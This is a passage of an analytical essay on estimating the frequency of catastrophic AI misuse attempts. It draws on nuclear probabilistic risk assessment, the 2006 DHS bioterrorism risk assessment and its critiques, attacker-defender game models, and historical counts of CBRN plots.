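# Estimating how often people attempt catastrophic misuse of AI

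## How nuclear plants measure initiating events, and what the AI counterpart would be

Catastrophic misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of AI systems to cause mass death or damage on a comparable scale. Researchers most often discuss biological and chemical weapons and attacks on the computers that run essential services. Estimating the risk requires knowing how often people attempt such attacks, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much harm a success would do. Researchers can study the chance of success by testing how much an AI system helps a novice, and the harm by modelling, for example, the spread of a disease. But nobody counts how often capable people set out to cause a catastrophe with AI, so every estimate of the risk has to get that number some other way.

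Nuclear safety engineers do have such a count. They use *probabilistic risk assessment*, which breaks a possible accident into steps, gives each step a frequency or probability, and multiplies these together. Ma's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* reports that the Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has supported the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in this work since the 1980s. The laboratory's figures are a useful standard for an AI estimate because they are good and it is easy to see why.

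### From a lost power line to a damaged core

*Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Johnson and Schroeder, 2017) defines an *initiating event* as an unplanned event that occurs while a reactor is in critical operation (running, with a self-sustaining chain reaction) and requires the plant to shut down to reach a stable state. Most initiating events do no damage. They matter because the safety systems must respond to each one, and an accident follows only if those systems fail.

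Engineers use an *event tree* to map what can follow an initiating event. The tree splits at each safety system into one branch where the system works and one where it fails. One initiating event is the loss of offsite power. A nuclear plant's safety equipment draws electricity from the grid, and it needs that electricity even after shutdown because the fuel keeps giving off heat. When the grid connection fails, emergency diesel generators should start. If they do, the plant cools down and the sequence ends. If they all fail, the plant is in a *station blackout*. The operators can still cool the core for a while with pumps that don't need alternating current, but the batteries run down, and unless someone restores power in time, the fuel overheats and the core is damaged.

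In an event tree, only the first number is a frequency, such as how many times a plant loses offsite power per year of operation. Each later number is the probability that a system fails, given that the sequence has reached that point. An analyst who overstates the initial frequency by a factor of ten therefore overstates the frequency of core damage by a factor of ten, however carefully the rest of the tree was built.

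### How to compute a frequency

The initial frequency is the number of events divided by *exposure*, the amount of time over which events could have occurred and been counted. The usual unit for reactors is the reactor-year, which is one reactor for one year. Johnson and Schroeder use a stricter unit, the reactor-critical-year, which is 8,760 hours of critical operation by one reactor. A reactor that is idle for a tenth of the year contributes 0.9 reactor-critical-years.

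Behind the division lies the Poisson model, which assumes that events arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate, λ (lambda). Over an exposure of t years the expected number of events is λt, and the probability of seeing exactly n events is

P(n) = (λt)ⁿ × e^(−λt) / n!

The value of λ that makes the observed count most probable is n/t. In the laboratory's study of lost power with data through 2009, *Analysis of Loss of Offsite Power Events* (2011), the total for running reactors is 37 events in 1,319.1 reactor-critical-years:

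37 / 1,319.1 = 0.028 per reactor-critical-year

That is about one event for every 36 years of operation. The denominator is less exact than its decimal point suggests. The analysts used data from 1986 onwards for losses caused by weather, but only from 1997 onwards for the other causes, because deregulation of the electricity industry had changed conditions. They then calculated the number of years that would make the overall rate equal the sum of the separate rates.

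The current figure is a little lower, at 0.0235 events per reactor-critical-year. *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events* (Johnson and Ma, 2024) reports 32 events in 1,362.25 reactor-critical-years between 2009 and 2023. If the events follow a Poisson distribution, the standard deviation of that count is about the square root of 32, or 5.7 events, so the rate has a standard error of about 18 percent from chance alone.

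*System Study* (Ma, 2025) puts the average probability that a plant's emergency power system fails during a 24-hour mission at 0.0018. In the event tree, multiplying this by the initiating-event frequency of 0.0235 gives about 0.00004, or one station blackout in roughly 24,000 reactor-critical-years. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reevaluation of Station Blackout Risk at Nuclear Power Plants* (2005) put the frequency of core damage from blackouts at about 3 in a million per reactor-critical-year. The comparison is rough because the inputs come from different decades, but it suggests that operators would end most blackouts before the core was damaged.

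Even for nuclear plants, the estimated rate depends on the period chosen. Johnson and Schroeder used 2009 to 2015 as their baseline and found 25 losses of offsite power in 647.53 reactor-critical-years, or 0.039 a year. Most of the events in the longer window evidently fell in its first half, and there were none in 2022 or 2023. At a constant rate of 0.0235 a year per reactor, the American fleet should have about two losses a year, and the chance of none in two given consecutive years would be about 1.4 percent. Johnson and Ma do find a statistically significant decline over the last ten years of their data. Still, a couple of years without a loss are a poor reason to relax, since the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists one at the South Texas 1 reactor in 2024.

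### When nothing has happened yet

Dividing n by t gives zero when the count is zero, and no engineer believes that a pipe which has never broken cannot break. The laboratory's analysts handle this with Bayesian statistics, in which they state a range of plausible rates beforehand and then revise it in the light of the record. Their starting point is the Jeffreys noninformative prior, a distribution designed to favour no particular rate strongly. After n events in t years, the average of the revised distribution is

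(n + 0.5) / t

In effect, the analysts add half an event to the record. *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident Frequencies for the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models* (Eide, Rasmuson and Atwood, 2008) applies this rule to small coolant leaks at boiling water reactors, one of the two American reactor types. There had been no such leaks in 574.5 reactor-critical-years, so the estimated frequency is 0.5/574.5, or about 0.0009 a year. If there had been none in 729 years, the estimate would have been about 0.0007.

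Adding half an event raises a count of 32 by less than 2 percent, but it changes the estimate much more when events are rare. *Rates of Initiating Events at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (2012) lists a single loss of a vital direct-current bus, a main connection in the plant's battery-backed power supply, in 1,281.5 reactor-critical-years. Simple division gives a rate of 0.0008 per reactor-critical-year, and adding the half-event raises it to 0.0012. When no events have been recorded, the numerator is only the half-event the analyst added, and all the information comes from the exposure.

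A count of zero also gives little information about the rate. Johnson and Ma found no losses of offsite power caused by the wider grid in 121.17 years of shutdown operation. Their average estimate is 0.004 a year, but the 90 percent credible interval, the range that contains the true rate with 90 percent probability given the data and the assumptions, runs from 0.000016 to 0.016, a factor of about a thousand. The 0.004 estimate depends mostly on the prior, so it should be quoted with the interval.

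Large pipe breaks are too rare for even this method to work. These are breaks in the main cooling circuit, wider than about five or six inches, that drain the reactor quickly. The *Initiating Event Data Sheet* (2007) gives frequencies of 6.8 per million reactor-critical-years for boiling water reactors and 1.3 per million for pressurized water reactors, the other American type. American pressurized water reactors together accumulate about 60 reactor-critical-years annually, so a rate of 1.3 per million implies an average of more than 12,000 years between breaks.

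These frequencies come from expert elicitation, a structured procedure in which specialists give numerical estimates and analysts combine them. The specialists had service records of existing pipes, models of how cracks grow, and knowledge of the materials. Their estimates still differed widely, and how analysts combine them affects the result. Eide and colleagues used a geometric average, because when estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, an arithmetic average mostly reflects the highest ones. They also used a later version of the elicitation and interpolated between pipe sizes. Their results were 14.8 and 2.7 per million, about double the earlier figures.

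For small leaks at boiling water reactors, Eide and colleagues derived a frequency of 0.0004 a year from expert elicitation, about half the 0.0009 a year estimated from a record with no such leaks. The two estimates are compatible, but the interval around the record-based estimate is so wide that many other expert estimates would be compatible with it too.

| Initiating event | Events counted | Reactor-critical-years | Frequency per reactor-critical-year | Source and basis |
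|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of offsite power | 32 | 1,362.25 | 0.0235 | Johnson and Ma: count |
| Loss of a vital direct-current bus | 1 | 1,281.5 | 0.0012 | *Rates of Initiating Events at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*: count plus half an event |
| Small coolant leak, boiling water reactor | 0 | 574.5 | 0.0009 | Eide and colleagues: half an event |
| Large pipe break, boiling water reactor | None used | None used | 0.0000068 | *Initiating Event Data Sheet*: expert elicitation |
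| Large pipe break, pressurized water reactor | None used | None used | 0.0000013 | *Initiating Event Data Sheet*: expert elicitation |

### Why the counts can be trusted

This arithmetic is simple, and anyone could apply it to terrorists. It is informative for reactors because power plants happen to meet certain conditions.

Nuclear plants must file licensee event reports, which cover every unplanned reactor trip (an emergency shutdown of the chain reaction). Johnson and Schroeder drew their events from these reports, and engineers with plant experience read and classified each one. Plants file many more reports than there are serious events. They issued 138 in 2023, of which the regulator's staff screened out 119 and analysed 19 as potential precursors of an accident (Hunter, 2024, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2023 Annual Report*). If a year's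 reports include no loss of offsite power, there is good reason to think none occurred.

The exposure is known too. There are fewer than a hundred reactors, and the regulator knows for how many hours each one ran.

Reactors are also similar enough for analysts to pool their data, though they differ more than one might expect. Johnson and Ma estimate that a plant near the bottom of the range loses offsite power 0.0014 times a year and a plant near the top 0.07 times, a fifty-fold difference. Geography explains some of this difference. *Analysis of Loss of Offsite Power Events* lists seven grid-related losses in 126.1 reactor-critical-years for the north-eastern grid's reliability council and none in 358 for the south-eastern council. Analysts can handle such differences because they have enough data to measure them.

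The frequency also depends on how the event is defined. Johnson and Ma count a loss of offsite power only when all of a unit's safety buses lose power at the same time and all its emergency generators have to start and supply them. They exclude partial losses and losses during which the reactor kept running. For the *Initiating Event Data Sheet*, analysts checked recorded losses of a vital alternating-current bus against the precise event that the risk models assumed, and excluded about three quarters of those losses. A definition loose enough to include them all would have made the frequency about four times as high.

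The Poisson model also requires independent events, but some losses of offsite power in the nuclear record are linked. On 14 August 2003, a failure of the North American grid cut offsite power to nine plants at once. Johnson and Ma count 43 losses between 2009 and 2023, including losses during shutdown, and 13 of these came from six incidents that each affected more than one reactor at a site. An analyst who treats those 13 losses as independent will be too confident in the resulting estimate.

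The condition that matters most for AI is that the causes, such as a relay failure, lightning hitting the switchyard or a tornado taking down a line, do not respond to the defences. A tornado is no more likely to strike while a diesel generator is under repair, and no less likely to strike a plant whose owner has bought a better one. Engineers can therefore estimate the frequency of the initiating event and the reliability of the generators separately, and multiply them. A saboteur might wait until a generator is under repair, and nuclear regulators leave sabotage out of these frequencies.

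### When does an attempt begin?

The AI counterpart of a lost power line is the attempt that starts a possible attack. A power line fails at a definite minute, whereas a person drifts towards violence, sometimes over years, and usually drifts away again. An analyst has to choose the point at which the event has occurred. Five stages are worth separating:

1. *Expressed interest*: a person tells others, or writes somewhere, that they want to cause mass death.
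2. *Request for help*: the person asks an AI system, or another human being, for something that would serve an attack.
3. *Preparation*: the person starts work, for instance by drawing up a plan, recruiting others or finding premises.
4. *Acquisition*: the person obtains or makes the materials, equipment or access that the attack requires.
5. *Use*: the person carries out the attack, whether or not it works.

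For a risk estimate, an *attempt* is deliberate work towards an attack that goes beyond talking or asking, so it begins at preparation. People do not always go through the stages in this order, and a trained chemist may never ask for help.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the choice. Imagine a country in which, every year, 10,000 people express interest in a catastrophic attack, 1,000 ask for help, 50 prepare, 5 acquire what they need and 1 goes through with it. A newspaper could call any of these figures the frequency of attempted misuse, and the highest is 10,000 times the lowest. A risk model can start from any of them, so long as the next number in the calculation belongs to the same stage:

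catastrophes per year = people who reach a stage per year × probability that a person at that stage goes on to cause a catastrophe

If one attack in ten succeeds, the imaginary country has 0.1 catastrophes a year, whether the calculation starts from use (1 × 0.1) or from requests (1,000 × 0.0001). Requests are the easiest thing for an AI company to count, but multiplying all 1,000 by the one-in-ten success rate of people who had already built a weapon gives 100 catastrophes a year, a thousand times too many. This mistake is easy to make because analysts tend to get the count from one source and the chance of success from another.

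No single stage is best for counting. Requests are plentiful, but students, novelists, safety testers and morbidly curious people send many of the same ones, and the text of a question rarely shows what the person meant to do. Actual use is unmistakable but very rare, which again leaves few or no cases to count. Preparation and acquisition are better evidence of intent, but they happen in private, and when the police interrupt a plot, nobody learns how far it would have gone.

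The analyst also has to decide what to count as one event. A single user may send forty requests in an evening, and a cell of a dozen people may share one plan. Linked reactor losses pose the same problem, but it is worse for misuse because people can read about one another's attempts and imitate them.

### The basic equation

Once the event has a definition, the frequency follows from a simple product:

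attempts per year = number of people in the group × attempts per person per year

The AI counterpart of the reactor-year is the person-year. If people make one attempt per 100 million person-years, a country of 300 million people should expect three attempts a year. The rate could also be measured among all adults, people with a degree in biology, members of violent movements, or the users of one AI system. Each group has its own rate per person, and the rate in one group is weak evidence about the rate in another unless there is some reason to think the groups are alike.

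The zero-event rule is dangerous here because its estimate depends entirely on how many people were observed and for how long. If researchers followed one million people for 20 years and found no attempt, the rule would give a rate of half an event per 20 million person-years, or 200 attempts a year in a world of 8 billion people. If they could establish that nobody on Earth had made an attempt in those 20 years, the rule would give 0.025 attempts a year, or one every 40 years. The estimates differ by a factor of 8,000 because the second group is 8,000 times larger. The larger group gives the better estimate if the record is complete. But researchers can watch a million people fairly closely and cannot watch 8 billion, and no reporting requirement would reveal the attempts they missed.

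Most of the attempts in such a total would pose little danger. A person who wants to start an epidemic and has no training, money or laboratory may work at it sincerely for a year and never come near success. The number that matters more for catastrophe is the number of attempts by *capable actors*, people or groups with the skill and resources to succeed, with or without help from AI:

attempts by capable actors per year = attempts per year × share of those attempts made by capable actors

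An analyst can also start with the number of capable people and the rate at which they make attempts. The two methods give the same answer if the inputs are right. One mistake is to apply the general population's attempt rate to the number of trained biologists. This assumes that scientific training neither attracts nor deters people who want to kill on a large scale, which might be true but needs evidence. Another mistake is to count only capable actors and then multiply by the success rate of everyone who tries. That rate is already lower because it includes incapable people, so the analyst discounts for incompetence twice.

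The capable share of a population depends on what help is available, whereas a relay's failure rate is roughly a fixed property of the relay. AI can therefore raise the number of capable attempts even if no more people want to make one. Anyone building a full AI risk model has to specify which term includes this effect, or it will be counted in several places.

The defences can also alter the record. When an AI company refuses a dangerous request and closes the account, the user may give up, or may switch to another company's model or to one that runs on a home computer, where nobody sees the questions. Either way, the company's own count of such requests falls by the same amount. By contrast, a plant that installs a better backup generator still loses offsite power as often as before and still reports it.

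## The earlier attempt to apply this method to bioterrorism

By the mid-1980s engineers could estimate accident frequencies well enough for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to set goals for how much risk a nuclear plant may pose. The Commission excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material from those goals. According to *Treatment of uncertainties for security-related design aspects of advanced reactors* (Smith, Youngblood and colleagues, 2021), the Commission saw no basis for measuring these risks and relied on fixed security requirements to control them. It also described the risks as very low and expected them to stay that way, which may well have been right, although by its own account nobody had measured them.

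### Planning for an attack without asking how likely it is

The security requirements start from a *design basis threat*, an official description of the attackers a plant must be able to defeat. The American versions are not public, but *Methods for the Enhancement of Security Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (Huning and Harrison, 2021) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency advises governments to write one. Officials screen intelligence for people with the motive, intention or ability to attack, draw up a representative attacker from what remains, and then adjust the description on policy grounds. Because of that adjustment, the design basis threat is partly a decision about how much protection to demand. The process does not require officials to estimate how often such attackers appear.

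The regulator then tests the plants with mock terrorist attacks, which GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a review by the US Congress's audit office, calls force-on-force inspections. Analysts also simulate attacks, and use the results to calculate how well the defences work:

effectiveness = probability that guards interrupt the attackers in time × probability that they then defeat them

If these probabilities were 0.9 and 0.8, the effectiveness would be 0.72, and the attackers would have a 28 percent chance of success. This chance is the basis for estimating *conditional risk*, the harm to expect if an attack happens.

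A plant owner can use conditional risk to choose between a second fence and a better guard post, but not between the fence and another diesel generator, because the generator's benefit is known per year and the fence's only per attack. Huning and Harrison see advantages in a full probabilistic assessment of security but doubt that anyone will produce one, because attacks on plants are not random failures, they have been too rare to yield a usable range of frequencies, and attackers learn from earlier attempts.

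### The assessment of 2006

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) attempted such an assessment for bioterrorism. A 2004 presidential directive had ordered one every two years to guide biodefence spending, and DHS hired the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor, to carry them out. The first assessment, completed in 2006, ranked 28 biological agents by risk (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*). Much of the assessment is secret. The fullest public account is the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of *A Call for Change*, the 2008 report by the National Research Council committee that reviewed the assessment.

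Battelle took its method from reactor safety. In slides that DHS (2008) later released, Battelle's Richard Denning told the committee that the move from nuclear accidents to bioterrorism was "in general straightforward". The event tree had 17 stages, beginning with the frequency of initiation, which is how often someone takes an action that begins the process leading to a release. This is roughly where preparation starts. Battelle estimated the frequency separately for international terrorist organisations, state-sponsored groups, domestic groups, and individuals or small groups. The later stages covered the attacker's choices of target and agent, the work of preparing the attack, the authorities' chances to stop it, and whether anyone would notice the release. Separate models estimated the deaths.

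The starting frequencies came from international historical data and what the slides call intelligence input. The table of values is blank in the public version, so an outsider cannot tell how much they were based on past attacks and how much on judgement. Past attacks alone cannot have had much influence, since Parnell and colleagues, who all served on the committee, describe bioterrorist attacks as too infrequent to supply much data. Battelle asked specialists, most of them its own staff, for the probabilities at later stages.

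The analysis represented each frequency as a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the frequency follows a bell curve. If analysts were 90 percent sure that one type of group starts between 0.001 and 0.1 attacks a year, the median would be 0.01, but the mean would be 0.027 because the distribution includes a small chance of much higher values. Expected deaths depend on the mean, so they depend heavily on where the analysts put the upper limit, which is hard to estimate from a sparse record.

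The overall frequency of attacks did not affect the results, because DHS divided each agent's risk by the total for all 28, so that the figures added up to 1. If every type of attacker were ten times as active, each agent's risk and the total would both be ten times as high, and the reported figures would stay the same. The mix of attackers could still change them. The National Academies committee similarly pointed out that sensors and quarantines that cut the expected deaths from every agent by two-thirds would leave the figures unchanged.

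In a technical review of the committee's draft, DHS (2008) replied that White House staff had found relative risks useful and that it could undo the division at the push of a button. Relative risk helps with choosing which vaccine to buy first, but not with deciding how much to spend on vaccines or whether the money would do more good in hospitals.

### What the reviewers found wrong

The committee made 13 recommendations. One was to delete the frequency stage, and the last was that nobody should base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected its faults.

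*Review of BTRA Modeling* (Washburn 2008), an operations researcher's appendix to the report, shows that a tree can validly start from several frequencies, which are added together. If four types of attacker start 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 attacks a year, there are 0.1 attacks a year in all, and 40 percent of them come from the last type. But this treats attacks as a Poisson process with a constant rate, and the committee did not believe the rate would stay constant. It argued that any detected attack, even a failed one, would change the probabilities throughout the tree, as the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 had shown. DHS would then have to estimate them again. By contrast, a loss of offsite power at a reactor in Ohio gives engineers no such reason to revise the rate for reactors in Georgia.

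The committee also found a mistake in how Battelle counted repeated attacks. Suppose a group has succeeded once, and each further attack succeeds with probability p until one fails. The expected number of successful attacks is then

1 / (1 − p)

With p at 0.9, this gives 10. Battelle's formula gave 1.25, and the replacement it offered after the committee complained gave 91. Since the model multiplied deaths by this number, the first formula would have produced one-eighth of the correct number of deaths. DHS admitted only one mathematical mistake in the whole assessment and maintained that it had not affected the results.

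Much of the remaining detail did not affect the result. Experts had supplied more than 3,000 probability distributions, one for each branch, to express how unsure they were, but the committee showed that expected deaths depend only on the average of each distribution. An expert who is certain that a probability is 0.2 contributes the same amount to the result as one who thinks it could be anything from 0 to 0.4, with an average of 0.2. Washburn advised asking for a single probability at each branch, while accepting that most of the numbers in a project like this have to come from experts.

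Parnell and colleagues also argue that the method would have led analysts to dismiss the risk of the September 11 attacks. Experts would have given small probabilities to the World Trade Center as a target and to airliners as the weapon, and multiplying these by the number of deaths would have produced a risk that looked insignificant. This example is weaker than it seems, because any one scenario should have a small probability when there are millions of them, and an event tree is meant to add them up. The committee gave a better example, in which scientists discover that an agent is far deadlier than they had thought. The assessment would then raise the number of deaths per attack but leave unchanged the probability that terrorists choose that agent.

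### Attackers who respond

Two targets are enough to show why this matters. An attack on either has a 0.6 chance of success, and the attacker is equally likely to choose either one. The chance that an attack succeeds is

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6

The defender now hardens the first target, which cuts the chance of success there to 0.2. If the attacker still chooses at random, the overall chance is

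0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4

If the attacker sees the new defences and switches to the second target, the chance of success is still 0.6 and the spending has not reduced the risk. An analyst who holds the attack probabilities fixed will miss this and report that the defender has removed a third of the risk.

The same analyst will also undervalue hardening the second target. With fixed probabilities, this cuts the risk from 0.4 to 0.2, the same gain as before. Against an attacker who switches targets, it cuts the risk from 0.6 to 0.2, which is the whole benefit of hardening both. A department that judges each project separately could therefore pay for many half-finished defences.

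Real attackers do look for weak points in security. The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, another chapter of the 2008 report, describes the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103. The terrorists checked in the bag containing the bomb at Malta, with an airline that had minimal security. Frankfurt and London then let it through without inspection because each airport assumed that somebody had already checked it.

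The size of the error from using fixed probabilities depends on what the attacker can see. If the defender hardens the first target in secret, the attacker has no reason to avoid it, and 0.4 is the right answer.

Attackers may also know things that the analyst does not. If half of the people who prepare a certain attack end up with something that works, and each can privately find out whether theirs does, those who failed will not attack. An analyst who counts the attacks carried out and gives each a 0.5 chance of working will then predict half the true number of successes. The 0.5 fairly reflected what the analyst knew, but the attackers knew more when they decided whether to go ahead.

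Both examples break a common formula, in which risk is threat (the probability of an attack) times vulnerability (the probability that it succeeds) times consequence. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepts dividing risk into these three parts, but concludes that multiplying them is an inadequate way to calculate the risk of terrorism. Simply multiplying them requires the terms to be independent, and an attacker who picks the weakest target makes threat depend on vulnerability.

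### Making the attacker's choice a result

The committee wanted the analysis to produce attack probabilities instead of taking them as inputs, and it offered three ways to do this. The first is a decision tree that replaces each random branch representing an attacker's choice with the option that does the most expected damage. The second is an optimisation model in which the defender invests, the attacker observes the investment and chooses what to do, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever is in place. The third solves a game many times with varying estimates of the damage and records how often each choice is best.

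A simple game shows how the probability of an attack can be calculated instead of estimated. Suppose a successful attack on target A does twice as much damage as one on target B. The defender can guard only one target and keeps the choice secret. An attack succeeds with probability 0.2 at a guarded target and 0.6 at an unguarded one. If the defender always guarded one target, the attacker would always choose the other, so each side has to be unpredictable. The defender does best to guard A five times in six, since the attacker can then expect the same damage from either target. The attacker does best to choose A one time in three, since the defender then gains equally from guarding either. That one-third follows from the damage and the chances of success, so it would change if the defences did.

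In this game, the attacker always attacks. The same is true of the committee's decision tree, which drops the frequency stage, and of its three-move model. These models predict where a determined enemy would strike and how much harm would follow, so they again estimate conditional risk, but with a cleverer opponent than the usual design basis threat. The committee did not ask DHS to predict what terrorists would do, and it expected its approach to give a conservative estimate, one that errs towards overstating the risk.

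### The case for keeping event trees

DHS objected that these models portray attackers as too clever. To choose the most damaging attack, a terrorist has to know which attack would do the most damage, and the US government cannot always predict this with its own models. A realistic model would need data on how much damage terrorists *expect* to do, which DHS did not have. DHS also denied having ignored the intelligence of its adversaries. The analysts who supplied the probabilities had discussed terrorists' aims and how they make decisions before giving their numbers.

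DHS also commissioned a note from two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, and released it with the slides. They agree that the probability of attack is by far the hardest part to estimate. But they argue that every probability depends on what the analyst knows at the time, and that analysts can start with current defences and enemies and estimate again whenever the defences change. For example, they expect that protecting airliners against shoulder-fired missiles would strongly deter people from attempting such attacks. They add that relative probabilities are easier to estimate than absolute ones, and that many people who could not put a number on a radiological attack would still call it more likely than a nuclear one.

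Ezell and von Winterfeldt also polled seven experts. Five agreed that event trees are useful for assessing terrorism risk, and the other two wanted to add other methods while keeping probabilities. The experts did not necessarily know the 2006 assessment, so their answers support event trees in general rather than Battelle's use of them.

Estimating again after each change is sound in principle, but in the example of the two targets, an expert would have to judge how likely the attacker is to switch, and an event tree doesn't help with that. A game model helps if the analyst knows something about the attacker. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) describes game theory as limited by how much analysts know about adversaries' knowledge, goals and resources. It also covers *adversarial risk analysis*, which replaces the assumption of a perfectly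 informed opponent with probability distributions over the opponent's goals, resources and beliefs. This analysis works best with a few well-understood opponents, such as the government of North Korea, and would be hard to apply to opportunistic terrorists.

The 2023 report treats event trees as one method among several, and DHS was still using them for nuclear terrorism. They are useful partly because they show which steps in a scenario are poorly understood. The US National Nuclear Security Administration told the report's committee that it splits a scenario into acquiring, processing, fabricating and using nuclear material so that it can direct research to the step it understands least.

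Analysts can combine the methods by giving each the part it handles best:

expected loss per year = attacks per year × sum over all targets of (probability that the attacker chooses the target × probability of success × loss)

The number of attacks a year has to come from counts or expert judgement, because no game model supplies it. A game model gives the choice of target, and tests give the probability of success. Suppose there are 0.01 attacks a year on two equal targets, of which 0.006 succeed before any hardening. The defender then hardens one target, and half of the attackers notice and choose the other. Attackers who notice succeed with probability 0.6 and those who don't with probability 0.4. The average is 0.5, which gives 0.005 successful attacks a year. If the new defences also persuade one attacker in ten to give up, the figure falls to 0.0045. Both results lie between the optimistic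 estimate of 0.004, which assumes attackers never change their choice of target, and the pessimistic estimate of 0.006, which assumes they always switch to the weaker one.

### How frequent would attacks have to be?

*Break-even analysis* avoids estimating the frequency by working backwards from a decision. The analyst calculates how often attacks would have to occur for a safeguard to be worth its cost:

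break-even frequency = yearly cost / (loss from an attack × share of the loss prevented)

A safeguard that costs $10 million a year and halves the $100 billion loss from an attack saves $50 billion per attack. It is worth buying if attacks happen more than 0.0002 times a year ($10 million divided by $50 billion), or once in 5,000 years. People who expect an attack every 20 years and people who expect one every 500 years can therefore agree to buy it.

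Attackers' responses complicate this calculation too. If nine in ten attackers switch to a route that the safeguard does not cover and do just as much damage, the safeguard prevents only 5 percent of the expected loss, and the break-even frequency rises to once in 500 years. Safeguards can also overlap. A second safeguard at the same price that halves the remaining loss saves $25 billion per attack, so attacks must be twice as frequent for it to pay for itself as for the first.

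A record with no attacks can hardly ever show that such a safeguard is a waste of money. Under the rule that adds half an event to an empty record, the estimated frequency would fall to 0.0002 only after 2,500 years without an attack. A low threshold doesn't prove that the safeguard is worth buying either, because the threshold falls as the assumed loss grows. With a loss of $10 trillion, the same safeguard would pay for itself if attacks came once in 500,000 years, and nobody knows whether attacks that destructive are more or less frequent than that.

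## Counts of past chemical and biological plots

The most direct way to estimate how often people attempt a catastrophe is to count past attempts. AI systems that might help with one are only a few years old, so most of the data has to come from older plots involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Researchers have compiled several lists of these plots, which give rates from 17 events a year to fewer than one a decade, depending on the list and on which entries an analyst keeps.

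### What the lists count

Carus (1998), in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, tried to document every publicly reported case since 1900 in which terrorists, criminals or covert state agents used, threatened to use, acquired, tried to acquire or took an interest in a biological agent. By the February 2001 revision, Carus had researched 269 alleged cases and accepted 180 as confirmed. A case needed an authoritative source, such as a government document, or two apparently independent unofficial ones, though a single report was enough for an anthrax hoax.

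Of the 180 cases, 137 were threats or hoaxes. Terrorists were responsible for 27 of the 180, and 13 of those 27 were threats or hoaxes. In another six, the terrorists wanted an agent but never got one. In the other eight they obtained an agent, and in five of those they used it or tried to.

These totals also depend on how long Carus had been looking. Carus first counted 12 terrorist cases, three of them in the 1990s. By 2001 the count was 27, with 19 in the 1990s. Carus took this as a sign of growing interest in biological agents, which is plausible, but the research relied on searches of electronic archives, which are fuller for recent years.

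The second list is a database of violent non-state actors run by START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025) reports 593 events between 1990 and 2024, all from public sources. The list covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons but leaves out purely criminal cases. An earlier version, START's *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database*, included attacks, failed attempts, plots and "proto-plots". According to *A Global Picture of Non-State Actors and CBRN* (Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci, 2014), the minimum for inclusion was a group discussing an agent, so some of these events are not attempts as defined here.

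Of the 593 Maryland events, about 77 percent involved chemicals and 22 percent, or roughly 132, involved biological agents. Only 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, and 28 of those were biological. Half of the biological events involved toxins, which are poisons made by living things, such as ricin from castor beans. Toxins can kill people exposed to them but do not spread from person to person, so they cannot start an epidemic. Binder found no biological attacks after 2011 that used anything other than a toxin.

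START also maintains the Global Terrorism Database, which covers terrorist attacks of every kind. Tin and colleagues (2022), in *Bioterrorism*, searched it for attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019 and found 33. A later review, *From pandemics to preparedness*, repeats that total. The online encyclopedia of the Union of International Associations (UIA) also gives 33 attacks, 21 of them in the United States, and lists 9 deaths and 806 injuries in all. A single poisoning in Oregon, described below, presumably accounts for 751 of the injuries.

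| What the analyst counts | Period | Events | Events per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ideological CBRN events (Binder) | 1990–2024 | 593 | 17 |
| All confirmed biological cases, including hoaxes (Carus) | 1900–2000 | 180 | 1.8 |
| Biological attacks and attempted attacks (Binder) | 1990–2024 | 28 | 0.8 |
| Biological terrorist attacks (Tin and colleagues) | 1970–2019 | 33 | 0.7 |
| Terrorists who obtained a biological agent (Carus) | 1900–2000 | 8 | 0.08 |

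Other published figures fall within this range. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) cites estimates of 0.35 to 3.5 biological crimes and terrorist incidents a year, many of them hoaxes or threats, and uses a figure of about one. Each of these rates could be right for its own definition, but none of the definitions is limited to deliberate work towards killing thousands of people. For American plots in general, START's *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States Data Codebook* has a rule much closer to that standard, which excludes people who made threatening statements but took no actionable steps.

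The events were also spread unevenly over time, which the averages don't show. Attacks in the Maryland data peaked with the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007 and the Islamic State between 2014 and 2017. At least 122 of the 284 attacks took place in or near an active insurgency. No year since 2017 has had more than ten events of any type, so the average of 17 a year is too low for the peaks and too high for recent years. A single organisation with a chemical workshop can make the Poisson model's assumptions false for several years.

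### From 581 attempts to 13

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) used the Maryland database to estimate the risk that an individual or a group of up to five people starts an epidemic. In the version he consulted, terrorists had made 581 attempts to obtain a CBRN weapon and succeeded in 263 (45 percent). The success rate was about 20 percent both for all attempts to obtain biological weapons (26 of 130) and for those made by individuals (10 of 48).

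The totals differ slightly from Binder's because START keeps adding events, including old ones discovered later. The earlier version had 517 events up to 2016. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng, Shin and colleagues, 2023) counted 565 up to 2020, of which 123 involved biological agents.

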